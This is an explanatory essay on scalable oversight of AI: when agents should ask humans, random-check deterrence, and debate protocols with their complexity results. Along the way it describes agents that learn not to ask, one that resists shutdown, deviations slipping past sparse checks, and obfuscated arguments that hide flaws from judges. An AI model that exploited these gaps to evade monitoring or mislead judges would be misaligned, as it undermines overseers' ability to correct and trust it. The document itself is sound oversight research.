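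The theorem therefore depends mostly on its assumptions. The ask-burden assumption excludes a person who privately benefits from being asked, for instance because the questions reveal what the agent is doing. The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players identical rewards, but that makes the theorem trivial. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as a specification for designers. A designer can choose the agent's reward and the reward that represents the person during training, but not what the actual person values.

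Small differences may matter too. If each player's private reward differs from the shared one by at most κ per step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is again the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, this upper limit is 40.

In the paper's gridworld test, an agent crosses a 10 × 12 grid. The fixed policy had learned an efficient route before the researchers added lava to it in three places. The simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know the way, and replaced a proposed move with a random safe one. Stepping into lava carried a penalty of 50, while asking and overseeing carried penalties of 0.1 each, so doing both was worthwhile whenever it prevented a violation risk above 0.4%. Within 2,500 training iterations, violations fell from about 15% to zero and the rate of intervention fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

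The players learned this by stepping into lava and being penalised. That is fine in a simulation, but Plaut and colleagues' agent has to avoid learning this way.

In a further test, one language model played the agent and another played the person on office tasks with unclear instructions, such as placing a first trade without knowing the amount. On tasks held out from training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. The researchers had marked the risky states in advance and attached penalties to them. A summary of *The Oversight Game* for the conference warns that people stop giving useful answers if an AI system asks too often. The game represents this only as a fixed penalty for each question, so the answers don't get worse as the agent asks more.

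### Predicting the answer and checking at random

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes Paul Christiano's suggestion for guiding every decision by an overseer's predicted answer while rarely consulting them. Each time the system needs feedback, it predicts what the overseer would say if consulted and acts on the prediction at once. With a small probability, such as 0.001%, it also sends the case to the overseer, whose answer can arrive much later and helps test and improve the predictor.

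A program that makes a million payment decisions a day would send the lawyer about ten. The lawyer could spend an hour on each, and the predictor would learn to forecast these careful judgements instead of hasty ones. Since the coin flip is unpredictable, the predictor has to treat every case as one the lawyer might see.

If the system acts on its predictions, it can fail because a prediction is wrong or because the person would have made the same mistake. The first failure is likely wherever the system understands people poorly. Arbital also points out that any form of oversight needs the system to "go along with it", which applies here too.

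Random checks might also deter a system that would gain by ignoring the predicted answer. Let g be its gain from one deviation that goes unnoticed, q the probability of a check, and P the penalty if a check catches it. If a caught deviation brings no gain, deviating is unprofitable on average when

(1 − q)g − qP < 0, which means P > g(1 − q)/q.

The penalty must exceed 99 times the gain if 1% of decisions are checked, and 99,999 times the gain if 0.001% are checked. If the overseer recognises only half the deviations they see, the multiple for 1% checking rises to 199.

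The calculation assumes that the system can't tell which decisions will be checked, and that the penalty affects its choices. A fine won't deter a system that doesn't value money, and the threat of a shutdown works only if the system prefers to keep running. Checks are also much better at catching repeated deviations than single ones. If 1% of decisions are checked, a system that deviates 300 times has about a 95% chance of being caught at least once, but a single irreversible transfer has a 99% chance of going through unchecked.

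### Agents that don't ask when they should

Suppose a fraudster sends the payment program an invoice for €210 in a supplier's name. If the program's description of an invoice includes only the amount, this one is €10 away from an invoice the lawyer approved, so the program pays it. The guarantee gives no protection, because local generalization is false for that description. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm needs to measure how far a situation is from earlier ones, but it doesn't need to know L or the full description behind the distance. They argue that measuring the distance is easier than building the description, though still far from trivial.

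Agents that compare hypotheses have a similar weakness. If all the models an agent considers plausible share a blind spot, they agree and the agent acts without asking. The theorems avoid this by assuming that the true model is among the agent's hypotheses. Nobody can check that assumption directly for a trained neural network. Occasional random queries offer some protection because they don't depend on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty, but they will probably miss a rare error.

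Sometimes an agent recognises that a situation is unfamiliar but has nobody to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. An agent that already has a policy for familiar inputs can then keep its average regret close to zero over time if its inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. No algorithm can do this if every input is far from anything familiar. Doing nothing must also be safe, as it often is when an agent is making a payment but rarely is when it is driving a car on a motorway.

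A guarantee for an algorithm with a built-in rule for asking doesn't carry over to a trained system that has learned to avoid asking. In the Oversight Game, such an agent acts without asking at every step, and the person can't intervene. Shared goals may not be enough to make an agent defer to the person. Overman and Bayati cite work on a related game in which an agent with the person's own goals resists shutdown because it has information the person lacks.

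Designers can instead take the decision away from the agent, as with the judge function described earlier. To save the lawyer's time, separate software could hold back only payments that are above €500 or go to a new recipient. A fixed rule like this will trigger many unnecessary questions and miss some important ones, but the agent's confidence and motives don't affect when the rule applies, as long as the agent can't send money any other way.

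## Judging work too large to read through a dispute between two AI systems

Holding back an AI system's output until a person has judged it is practical for a payment, which a lawyer can check in minutes, but much less so for the 1,024-clause contract, which takes the lawyer about 85 hours. Debate adds a second AI system that looks for faults, which can reduce the lawyer's checking to a single query.

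The system that drafted the contract is the defender, and the second system is the challenger. The defender claims that every clause is acceptable. The challenger either concedes or names one clause that it expects the lawyer to refuse, and the lawyer judges only that clause. If the lawyer refuses it, the challenger wins and the contract fails. Otherwise the defender wins and the contract passes.

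A challenger that can find a bad clause wins by naming it, but if every clause is acceptable, it loses whichever one it names. One answer from the lawyer therefore settles whether all 1,024 clauses are acceptable, provided that the challenger can predict the lawyer's answers and is trying to win. Checking for contradictions takes no more queries, because the challenger can name two clauses together, such as 12 and 700, and the lawyer reads only those instead of checking all 523,776 pairs.

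This fails if the two systems cooperate, because the challenger could then name a good clause on purpose. Irving and colleagues therefore make debate a zero-sum game, in which one system's gain is the other's loss. They considered rewarding both systems for honesty, but nobody has a definition of it to base the reward on, and the systems might agree on lies that sound consistent.

### Halving the disagreement

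In the contract, the challenger can point at the fault because every clause is already on the page. A long calculation may have no written record of its steps. Suppose an AI system runs a simulation of 2^20 (1,048,576) steps and reports only the final state. The overseer could check any single step but not all of them. Debate finds the step to check as follows:

1. The defender reports the state of the simulation after 524,288 steps, which is halfway.
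2. The challenger picks the half that it considers wrong.
3. The defender reports the state in the middle of that half, the challenger picks again, and so on.
4. After 20 rounds, a single step is left. The verifier checks whether it really leads from the state before it to the state after it, and queries the overseer if the step involves human judgement.

If the reported final state is wrong, no midpoint can make both halves right. A challenger that has run the simulation itself can therefore always pick a wrong half, until it reaches a wrong step. If the final state is right, a defender that reports the true midpoints wins whatever the challenger picks. The verifier reads 20 intermediate states and checks one step. (The rules for this protocol in the appendix by Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the halves the wrong way round, so the debate would continue with the half that the challenger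 didn't dispute. Their proof relies on continuing with the disputed half.)

Irving and colleagues show how the same method works for counting prime numbers. There are 82,025 primes below 2^20. Suppose the defender claims 82,026, of which 43,390 are in the lower half of the range. That leaves 38,636 for the upper half, which is one too many, so the challenger disputes the upper half. After 20 rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. Until then, the verifier has done nothing harder than addition and subtraction, and now it tests that number.

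Debates in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. In an example from the same paper, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one system expects that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about beaches or temperatures unless the outcome depends on them. If the first system switches its recommendation to Hawaii, it loses, because it has stopped defending Alaska against Bali.

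A system also loses if its opponent refutes any one of its points. This rule keeps the debate short, but people may find it hard to apply. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge might still believe an emotionally convincing point after learning that another point from the same system was misleading.

### One branch or the whole tree

The alternative to following one line of argument is to answer every part of the question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate with two proposals of this kind. In factored cognition, a person splits a difficult task into manageable subtasks. Iterated amplification starts from ordinary human judgement and uses machine learning to automate and extend it. According to Irving and colleagues, this method trains one component to generate subquestions and another to answer the original questions, and only the second is needed after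 training.

Splitting the contract into halves ten times gives a tree with 1,024 leaves, one for each clause. Answering the question at the top by combining answers from below requires answering all 1,024 leaves. The simulation's tree has over a million. A debate follows only one branch of each tree, which takes ten choices for the contract and 20 for the simulation, and then checks the leaf at the end.

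Amplification can still save human time because a trained model can answer most of the leaf questions. But a mistake in any of those answers can spread up the tree, and amplification has no opponent with a reason to point it out. Debate does have an opponent, but the result depends on that opponent choosing the right branch every time.

### What debate can decide in principle

To work out how far debate can extend a weak judge, Irving and colleagues use H, their polynomial-time stand-in for the person. If H has to answer a question q alone, it can handle the problems in P, the class that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If one system may show H a piece of evidence, H can handle every problem in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. If a second system may reply, the answer is yes when there is some statement x such that H decides for the first system whatever reply y the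 second one gives. Each further statement adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀):

q has the answer yes if and only if ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Debate with optimal play can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question (DEBATE = PSPACE).

The first direction of the proof uses a textbook theorem that every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form above, so each ∃ can become a statement by the defender and each ∀ a statement by the challenger. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins with optimal play by going through all possible debates one at a time, as it can for games of Go with a limit on turns.

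The halving protocol gives some intuition for why debate can settle such large problems. A calculation with polynomial memory may take 2^n steps, but n rounds are enough to find the single step that needs checking.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To report the midpoint of a calculation with 2^100 steps, the defender has to compute it, which would take about 20 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The two systems also have to be similar in strength, since a much stronger defender might tell lies that the challenger can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both.

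The debaters must also play optimally, and training may not achieve this. If each statement has 1,000 bits, there are N = 2^1000 possible statements, far too many to try. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, consider a learner that can look up the best reply to everything its opponent has done so far. (They call this lookup an oracle, which is unrelated to the overseer.) They cite a proof that an efficient learner can still have regret on the order of √N. Adding random noise before each lookup reduces this to about √(T ln N) over T debates. Leaving constants aside, the average loss falls to 0.1 per debate after about 70,000 debates, if each debate is worth at most 1. But this calculation counts each lookup as a single step, and finding the best reply among 2^1000 statements is the hard part.

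H also always judges what it sees correctly, whereas people tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that, above some level of judging ability, only the debaters limit what debate can achieve in practice, but they leave open whether people reach that level.

Some questions may need more rounds of debate than is practical. Irving and colleagues would let a system claim that the debate can't be settled within, say, 100 moves. The two systems then play those moves, and the claim fails if the opponent settles the question in that time. The judge must require this test, because otherwise a system could avoid any question by claiming not to know the answer.

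### Debaters with limited time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues drop the assumption that the debater arguing for the correct answer has unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, this debater needs only polynomial time, not much more than the task itself would take, but must still be able to beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The verifier must work much faster than either debater and make few queries to the overseer.

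The halving protocol meets these requirements when the calculation takes polynomial time. A second protocol also reduces how much the verifier has to read. It uses cross-examination, in which the verifier questions separate copies of a debater that can't see each other's answers. For language models, this can be as simple as removing the earlier messages from the context. The defender writes out the whole calculation, the challenger gives the location of one supposed mistake, and the verifier reads only that step and the earlier bits it depends on. In the contract example, the defender predicts the lawyer's answer on each clause, and the challenger points to a prediction it thinks is wrong.

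In the table, T is the number of steps in the original calculation, S is the memory it uses and l is the length of one query to the overseer. The entries show how each quantity grows, ignoring constant factors. The last row is for the protocol in the next part, where K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in the answers.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Queries to the overseer |
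|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Random answers | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

These guarantees cover fewer problems than the result DEBATE = PSPACE. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning at polynomial length, in steps that a person with enough time could check in full. The defender can come up with both the solution and the argument for it, as when a language model drafts a contract and then justifies every clause. But the theorems don't apply if an AI system reaches a correct answer through reasoning it can't write out this way. If both debaters are allowed to exceed this limit, a dishonest one may produce an argument whose flaw the honest one can't find in a reasonable time.

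The debaters also have to predict human answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not be able to do this, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

### When the overseer's answers are random

Different lawyers may disagree about the same clause, so a realistic model has to allow for random answers. The halving protocol doesn't work in that case, as Irving and colleagues point out, because a dishonest defender can choose the random outcomes. For example, it could report that 20 coin tosses all came up heads. Each toss is plausible, so the challenger has no single step to object to, but the probability of the whole sequence is about one in a million.

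Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by having the two debaters generate the random outcomes together. The defender claims that a procedure M outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3, and the challenger disputes this. They go through M's T steps in order, and at each step they do the following:

1. The defender states the probability p̂ that this step gives a 1, given the earlier results it depends on. For example, it might state that a randomly chosen lawyer would accept clause 40 with probability 0.75.
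2. Each debater obtains a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. Both copies are supposed to choose at random.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which becomes 0.3.
4. If the result is at most p̂, this step counts as a 1, and otherwise as a 0. Since 0.3 is below 0.75, clause 40 counts as accepted.
5. The challenger lets the debate continue or stops it to dispute p̂.

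If the challenger never stops the debate, the verifier outputs the result of the last step. If the challenger stops it, the verifier collects r fresh answers to the disputed question and calculates the share of 1s. The challenger wins if this share differs from p̂ by at least 1/(4d); otherwise, the defender wins. The numbers r and d are fixed in advance.

If at least one of the two numbers in step 2 is random, the fractional part of their sum is random too, so neither debater can steer the outcome alone. The defender can still lie about p̂, but the challenger can then have that one probability checked.

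The verifier's check can't be perfectly accurate, so small errors in the probabilities must not change the final result much. The protocol therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz. This means that for every input x and every other oracle O′,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| ≤ K · max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

If no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability that M outputs 1 changes by at most K percentage points.

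Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition with a survey of n people. Small errors barely affect the average answer, but they can change whether the number of yeses is odd or even. If each of 1,024 answers has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the odd-or-even result will be wrong about 44% of the time.

The contract rule is also very sensitive, because a single refusal fails the contract. Lowering each clause's chance of acceptance from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability that all 1,024 pass from 100% to 36%. K is 1,024 for this rule, compared with 1 for a procedure that draws one clause at random and outputs the overseer's answer.

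### The price of one disputed step

The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and r to 192d² ln 100. (The paper just writes "log", but the proof uses a bound with powers of e, so it means the natural logarithm.) For K = 1, this gives

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million

human judgements whenever the challenger disputes a question to the overseer. At five minutes each, they would take one lawyer about 830 years of 2,000 working hours. For K = 10, the number is nearly two billion, and for the contract rule it is about 21 trillion.

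The number is so large because the verifier has to measure a probability very precisely. With K = 1, the permitted difference of 1/(4d) is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reviews studies on caffeine and learning. It leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. The system would win a dispute about this prediction only if the share of raters who see the flaw were between about 74.8% and 75.2%.

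A tighter proof might reduce the constants. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a machine-checked version of the theorem, uses different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend trusting in case of doubt. But an ordinary opinion poll with a margin of error of 1/600 needs about 346,000 answers if opinion is evenly divided, so the protocol would still need many answers at this precision even with better constants.

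As the theorem states, the number of judgements still doesn't depend on the length of the work. For K = 1, the same 19.9 million judgements are enough for a thousand steps or a trillion. But asking the overseer every question once takes fewer judgements unless there are more than 19.9 million questions. A single debate is also guaranteed to give the right result with a probability of only 60%. The defender wins with probability at least 3/5 if its claim is right and at most 2/5 if the correct answer is no. Taking the majority of about 65 debates raises the guarantee to 95%, but the challenger may dispute a step in each of them.

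For the contract, changing the question takes much less work. We can define a clause as acceptable if most lawyers would accept it, instead of having the debaters predict the exact share who would. Each clause then has a fixed right answer, and the challenger can point to a clause as one most lawyers would refuse. If at least 60% of lawyers agree on the clause, a random sample of 231 gives the right majority with a probability of about 99% or more. This doesn't work if opinion is almost evenly divided, but then it is doubtful whether the standard has a clear answer for that clause.

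### How many bits the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) counts the bits the judge reads rather than the answers people give. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f as the fewest bits the judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well. The debaters have unlimited computing power and can write as much as they like.

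Suppose a circuit with s gates computes f, and each gate turns two bits into one. The defender claims that f(x) = 0 and writes down the value of every gate. The challenger then gives the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or of the final gate if the defender has written a 1 there. The verifier reads the gate's number, its value and its two inputs, a total of log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit with 2^20 gates.

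For shallow circuits, another protocol requires the verifier to read only one bit more than the number of layers. The contract rule can be written as ten layers of AND gates that combine the 1,024 clauses in pairs. Starting from the final gate, the system that claims there is a bad clause says at each gate which of the two inputs leads to that clause. The verifier reads these ten bits, which identify the clause, and one more bit for whether it is acceptable.

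The verifier must read at least 11 bits in any protocol here. If it reads only ten, choosing each based on the bits it has already read, it can look in at most 1,023 places across all possible runs, so at least one clause could never affect the verdict. In general, if f depends on all n bits of its input, the verifier must read more than log₂ n bits. A verifier that chooses at random where to look must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits to keep its error rate at or below 1/3.

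The main theorem states that the functions with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by allowing the computer extra information of polynomial length, which may depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself. The proof of one direction writes the polynomial-time judge from the original debate theorem as a circuit. After the debate, the defender also writes out the value of every gate in the circuit, and the challenger points to a supposed error, so the verifier checks only one step of the judging. For the other direction, a verifier that reads only O(log n) bits can be written as a lookup table of polynomial size, which can serve as the extra information.

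The paper concludes that an input of a million bits requires only about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That figure is too low in general, because O(log n) leaves out a constant factor. If the judge's circuit has n³ gates, for example, the protocol needs about 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

Researchers don't know of any specific problem in NP that requires much more than the minimum number of bits. Suppose someone proved that a specific problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits. Since log₂ s + 3 bits are always enough, any circuit for that problem would need at least 8n gates. According to the paper, the best proved lower bound for a specific problem of this kind is about 5n gates, so the proof would be a breakthrough in circuit theory. The lack of known examples is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

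The main limitation for oversight is that the debaters and the verifier all have to know the circuit, and nobody can write a circuit for a lawyer's judgement. The paper leaves open how queries to people would change the count, and whether the count stays logarithmic when the debaters have limited computing power.

### A challenger that doesn't know where the fault is

In most of these protocols, the challenger has to find the part of the defender's argument that is wrong, which can take far more computing power than producing the argument. A protocol from October 2026 avoids this by having the challenger choose a part at random, with probabilities that depend on how the argument fits together. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it.

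Suppose the defender states that 66 of the papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the defender is wrong about at least 17. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a false statement. But if the defender states that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false statement may be enough to change the result, and the chance can fall to one in 50.

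Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, extends this calculation to other ways of combining answers. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the overall result if we reversed them all. We give each answer a nonnegative weight so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest total weight that allows this. The challenger picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight. If the overall result is false, correcting all the false answers would change it, so the false answers form a sensitive block. The challenger therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, ρ is about 3.9 when there are 66 supporting papers, and it rises to 50 when there are only 50.

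The protocol repeats this step until it reaches a question the overseer can answer:

1. The defender splits its claim into smaller ones and states which of them are true.
2. The challenger calculates ρ. If it is above a limit fixed in advance, the defender loses at once.
3. Otherwise, the challenger picks one of the smaller claims at random using the weights, and the defender has to justify its answer for that claim in the same way.

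If the original claim is false and there are d levels, the defender loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where ρ is now the limit. Suppose there are three levels, each claim splits into 99, and the limit is 4. The tree then has 970,299 leaves. One debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so 191 debates expose it with probability at least 95%. Each debate ends with at most one query.

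The limit also excludes some true claims. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, an honest defender loses under a limit of 4 unless it can find a less fragile argument. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because we should distrust an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. But some requirements are fragile by nature. The contract has a ρ of 1,024 because every clause has to be acceptable. Even with a limit that high, reaching 95% would take 3,067 debates, about three times as many queries as reading every clause, whereas a challenger that can find the bad clause needs only one query.

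The new protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, the earlier method by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, but gives stronger guarantees. It guarantees correct results for each question, while the earlier method does so only on average over many questions. Following the rules honestly is also the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does, whereas in the earlier method the challenger's winning strategy may depend on what the defender does.

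Li and colleagues also prove that the number of queries can't be much lower. To give the right result with 95% probability, the challenger and the judge together need at least 0.9ρ^d queries, which is 58 in the example with three levels. The proof assumes that every leaf contains a different question and that human judgement is a black box. The bound also counts the challenger's predictions of human answers as queries, so the overseer may have to answer far fewer. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate needs only one query to the overseer for the same kind of tree, but its running time grows with the number of leaves.

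Getting below this bound would require knowing something about how people reach their judgements. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, as the proof of IP = PSPACE would require, but they leave open whether weaker access would help.

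## Dealing with arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate saves the overseer's time only if the challenger can tell which part of an argument is wrong. In the contract example, the challenger can read every clause and predict which one the lawyer would refuse. But a dishonest defender can sometimes give an argument that both systems know is wrong, although neither can find the error. Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran into this while testing debate with people as debaters and judges, and in *Debate update* they called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

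Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one is false, and the challenger can only guess which. The challenger will pick the false step in about one debate out of 1,000. In the rest, the overseer checks a correct step and the defender wins. For a 95% chance of finding the false step, the overseer would have to check 950 steps, which is almost as much work as reading the whole argument.

### Hiding a flaw without knowing where it is

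The simplest example uses prime factors. If someone multiplies two large, secret primes, a computer can quickly show that the result isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors. A defender who claims the number is prime can split the possible values of its smaller factor into two ranges and claim that neither contains a factor. The challenger knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one. If it could always pick the range that contains the factor, repeating the split about 1,000 times would lead it to a factor of a 2,048-bit number, so choosing correctly is as hard as factoring.

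Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to defeat debate, because the challenger could explain to the judge why factors are so hard to find. They also give a more general construction. Suppose the defender has to argue for a false statement F. It picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is as likely to be true as false. Then it makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

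Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The defender can split each claim again using another statement that nobody can settle, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one.

The defender picks a statement that is probably true if its answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if its answer is wrong. It argues that the statement is true and supports its answer, then defends the statement in the same way. After many repetitions, the defender is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

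### Honest arguments can look the same

The experiments used physics questions, for example about an iceberg or a ball on a string. The judges had passed a short reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, one could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying.

A judge can't reject an argument just because it is long and every step matters, since honest arguments can have the same form. In the study, debaters wrote out less than half the steps of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. To decide for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim. If 60 claims each independently have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 55%.

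In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument. One debater says it is reliable, and the other says it has a flaw somewhere. Almost any step the judge checks will be correct. The honest debater may have a good reason to distrust the argument, such as long experience with similar problems, but be unable to explain that reason to a layperson.

This evidence consists of worked examples and does not show how often such arguments succeed. The researchers also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

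### Why the guarantees for debate don't apply

The theorem DEBATE = PSPACE assumes that the honest side can compute whatever it needs, including the factors of a large number, but real AI systems can't. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have only polynomial time, we can essentially trust only conclusions they could fully verify themselves. Doubly-efficient debate works within this limit by requiring the defender to write out the whole argument. The original hope was that if debaters examined a small part of an argument far too long to write out, we could trust the rest.

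Changing who wins when nobody finds a flaw doesn't solve the problem. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a debater in classic debate loses if they can't point out a flaw in the other side's argument, so a dishonest debater can force a draw with an obfuscated argument. If the judge instead rejects every argument that might be obfuscated, they will also reject many honest ones.

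### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the challenger no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover then has to show that an estimate is wrong, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

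The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover says whether the original claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The software draws a yes or no with that probability. If the result matches the prover's answer, the prover gets a small reward.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims.
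3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The software draws one combination from these probabilities and works out whether the current claim would be true in that case. The prover gains or loses a reward depending on how this compares with the estimator's earlier probability.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
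6. When the current claim is simple enough, the overseer judges it, and this answer takes the place of the random draw.

The reward in steps 4 and 6 is

(1/ρ)^k · a · (v − p),

where p is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's guess a is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number k counts how many breakdowns remain before the overseer's question, so each reward can be ρ times as large as the one before. If there are d breakdowns in total, the small reward in step 1 is (1/ρ)^(d+1). The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

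### What an obfuscated argument earns

Suppose the original claim is false and the prover says it is true. It splits the claim into ten subclaims, all of which would have to be true, and repeats this twice, so the full argument has 1,000 steps. One is false, and nobody knows which. With ρ = 4, the estimator can answer like this:

| Steps covered by the current claim | Estimator's probability that it is true | Weight of the reward |
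|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 1/64 |
| 100 | 90% | 1/16 |
| 10 | 99% | 1/4 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 1 |

These numbers are consistent. The estimator is certain that exactly one of the ten first subclaims is false, so each has a 90% chance of being true and the original claim has no chance. The random draws therefore match the estimator's earlier probabilities on average, and the prover gains nothing from them whichever direction it guesses.

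In the last round, the prover might say that 99.9% is too low. It gains 0.001 if the step is correct, which happens 999 times in 1,000, and loses 0.999 if the step is false, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero if it says "too high". An honest answer to the original question would have earned the initial reward of 1/256, so a prover that lies receives 1/256 less on average.

### Stable and unstable arguments

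The protocol treats some honest arguments as badly as obfuscated ones. Suppose all 1,000 steps are correct, but the estimator gives the same probabilities as before. An honest prover then misses the initial reward of about 0.0039 and gains only 0.001 in the last round, so lying leaves the estimator 0.0029 better off.

To prevent this, the honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on small errors. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

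P(the combined answer is wrong) ≤ ρ · ε.

This must hold for every ε, no matter how the errors are related. The smallest such ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity that Li and colleagues use in their later protocol.

Suppose a claim has ten subclaims, all true. If the claim requires all ten, one error overturns it. When each subclaim has a 1% chance of error and no two errors happen together, the combined answer is wrong 10% of the time, so ρ is 10. If the claim requires only six of the ten, five errors have to occur together to overturn it. The combined answer is then wrong at most 2% of the time, and ρ is 2.

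With the six-of-ten rule, an estimator can make a true claim look certainly false only by giving some subclaim at least a 50% chance of being false. Over three levels, this error shrinks from 50% to 25% and then 12.5%, so the honest prover gains at least 0.125 when the overseer answers. That is more than the initial reward of 1/16 (0.0625) that the estimator tried to avoid giving. The rule also makes it harder for a dishonest prover to hide flaws, because a false claim must have at least five false subclaims out of ten.

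Designers could instead set ρ to 10 and accept arguments that depend on every subclaim. But the reward for a correct answer would then fall to 1/10,000, and training might need about as many debates as the argument has steps before it gave a useful signal.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. If the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim it uses and all its breakdowns are ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. For any given prover, there is also an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward at or below

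c / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where c is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. A larger estimator can make η smaller. This limit on dishonest provers doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may lead the protocol to reject a true claim, but it doesn't make lying profitable.

An earlier version of the theorem incorrectly defined stability by how likely each subclaim was given the answers to previous ones. The July 2026 correction uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

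The guarantee is demanding even in the small example. To ensure that a prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly once training has reached an equilibrium, the theorem requires each of its two conditions on the argument to hold on all but about one in 25,600 questions. Ignoring constants, the proof's upper limit on the estimator's size is about 6 × 10^19 operations multiplied by the length of the claim, and each operation may consult the prover. The largest factor in this limit is 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each breakdown. For ten subclaims, it is about a billion. The estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, only if breakdowns are small and the other quantities stay moderate. A trained estimator might need far fewer operations than the limit allows.

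The proof also doesn't give a practical way to build the estimator. Its procedure is to search repeatedly for a test the prover could use to distinguish the estimates from the truth, and to adjust the estimates until no such test remains. Each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, so developers have to hope that training finds something close to it.

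In principle, the people training the prover can tell from its average reward whether training has worked, because a prover that often lies can't reach 1/ρ^(d+1) against a good enough estimator. But a dishonest prover could reach the same average reward against a weak estimator.

### Which tasks meet the conditions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stable arguments in fields where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, such as empirical science and law. They also cite a system that writes code and supports it with many tests. A reviewer may doubt that any single test shows much but still think the code probably works if the tests cover it well. This reasoning is plausible for ordinary functions, but not for a security claim that a single overlooked bug would make false.

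A long mathematical proof fails the condition because one wrong step invalidates it. The contract also fails it if every clause has to be acceptable. One suggestion in the paper is that the systems prove mathematical subclaims in a language such as Lean, whose proofs a computer can check, and debate only the rest.

Pieces of evidence that share a source can all be wrong together. If ten studies use the same faulty dataset, a breakdown of the argument that counts them as ten separate reasons would overstate the case. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) proposed independent evidence as a way to make arguments stable in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, but asked whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

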